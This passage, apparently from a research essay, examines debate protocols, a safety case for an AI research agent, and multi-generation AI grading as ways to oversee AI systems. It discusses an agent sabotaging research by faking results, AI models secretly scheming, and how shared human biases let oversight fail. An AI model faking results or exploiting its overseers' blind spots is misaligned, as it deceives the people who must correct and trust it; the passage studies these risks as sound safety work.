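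A single fraction also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. Roger Dearnaley replied to Irving that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated. Tiredness mostly causes random errors, but manipulation causes errors in the direction the manipulator chooses.

In practice, Bob also can't write down his verdict on every possible question in advance. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. The protocol resets Cliff every time and checks on a random sample that he doesn't reject too many questions. But Cliff would have to foresee a great deal about the debate, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid that. It is also unclear what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, as real ones do.

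### A safety case that leaves out values

The safety case sketch deals with human error mainly by limiting the questions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In this one, a company uses an AI agent to do AI research, and the main danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by faking results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, doing what would take a person a week or two. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre.

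The safety argument for debate is that training through debate makes the agent honest most of the time, further training during use keeps it that way, and a few bad actions couldn't do serious harm in this setting. UK AISI concludes that this argument isn't very strong with current techniques.

Buhl and colleagues restrict the agent to "conceptual and empirical questions" about AI research and development, and exclude questions that involve value judgements. They expect people to have less systematic bias on the questions that remain. One of their examples is how a program that operates a computer should store information for reuse. Engineers can test several designs and see which works best, so this question is much easier to check than most conceptual questions in philosophy.

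These limits would be harder to keep to on other research tasks. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking a finished paper by debating whether it contains false claims and whether it is informative about the original question. Whether a paper is informative depends partly on what its readers care about. Buhl and colleagues would accept the paper only if it passed several debates in a row, but repeating the debate wouldn't catch a bad paper that appeals to a bias all the judges share.

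A year later, three of the sketch's four authors co-wrote a more pessimistic paper. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none is trying to deceive anyone. The paper attributes this risk to "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Such tasks are common in AI safety research, and many have little to do with values.

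One judgement people have to make is what an experiment shows about a system that nobody can safely test in the situations that matter. Another is how to combine evidence. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes ten hypothetical papers, each giving some evidence that the next AI isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goal. All ten may rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. Suppose we start with a 50% chance of scheming, and each paper alone would double the odds against it. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, so the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. If the shared theory means that together they provide only as much evidence as one paper, the odds are 2 to 1 and the chance is about 33%.

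Every paper in this example could be correct about its own evidence and uncertainty. Bob could still help by pointing out the shared theory, which a reader of ten long papers might miss. But the judge would then have to decide how much the papers overlap, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing debate protocols have no good way to handle this. They also note that scientists have often been wrong together, as when 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. Experiments eventually corrected them, but with a dangerous AI, the correction might come only after its release.

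Debates about engineering tasks like the storage example can therefore probably exclude value judgements, but this doesn't remove the main source of error. People may be systematically bad at estimating the chance that an AI is scheming, even though the estimate involves no value judgement in principle. Deciding whether that chance is low enough to release the AI is a value judgement, and the company has to make it somewhere. If it is kept out of the debate, a person at least makes it openly, but they still depend on an estimate that debaters helped to produce.

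### Can each generation grade the next?

A more ambitious idea is to start with human judgement and gradually replace it with something better. Bentham's Bulldog calls one version the "escalating ladder". Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, and developers use the grades to make AIs that are better at philosophy than most people. Those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. The graders are supposed to reward skill in reasoning rather than agreement with their own conclusions, except where a conclusion is so absurd that something must have gone wrong.

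The plan relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. Many people can tell that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher, and very few could have written his books. If this is true at every level, each generation can judge work that is a little better than its own.

Some evidence supports the premise. The LMCA raters mostly agreed about which critiques were good, including many they might not have thought of themselves. In the experiment by Marcoci and colleagues, even novices usually picked the explanation with the more accurate answer, but people with expertise in judging reasoning did so more often. Recognising good reasoning is a skill, and a grader far less capable than the author may not have enough of it.

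Parfit is also an easy case, because other philosophers have been criticising his arguments for decades and a reader today knows which ones survived. Someone grading a new argument has to work out whether there is a good objection to it, and finding that objection can be as hard as writing the argument was. Claude Opus 4 failed at this when it praised a worthless critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument. Debate could help, since an opponent has a reason to find the objection and the grader only has to assess it, but the result still depends on how well the grader does that.

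Mistakes could also build up from one generation to the next. If each of ten generations has an independent 5% chance of introducing a lasting error into its standards, the chance of at least one such error is about 40%. An error that the human philosophers made at the start could persist even if no later generation added any. If they all overrated a certain kind of intuition, they would teach the first AIs to overrate it, and those AIs would mark down any successor that disagreed.

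Bentham's Bulldog proposes building several ladders and trusting them where they agree. Comparing them wouldn't reveal the human philosophers' original mistake if every ladder started from the same people, or from people with the same education.

He acknowledges that the ability to recognise good philosophy might fail beyond some level, though this would surprise him. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks AIs that fell short of that would probably still get closer than people do. Forethought's Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him, doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. They also discussed whether anyone could tell that an AI had become better at philosophy than every human.

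Philosophy departments could test the lower part of the ladder now. Undergraduates could grade anonymous papers by graduate students and professors, with and without a debate about each paper, and researchers could compare their grades with the grades experts gave after long discussion. If the undergraduates did badly even with the debates, that would cast serious doubt on the ladder. If they did well, the premise would have support up to the level of the best human philosophers, but the plan depends on it holding beyond that level.
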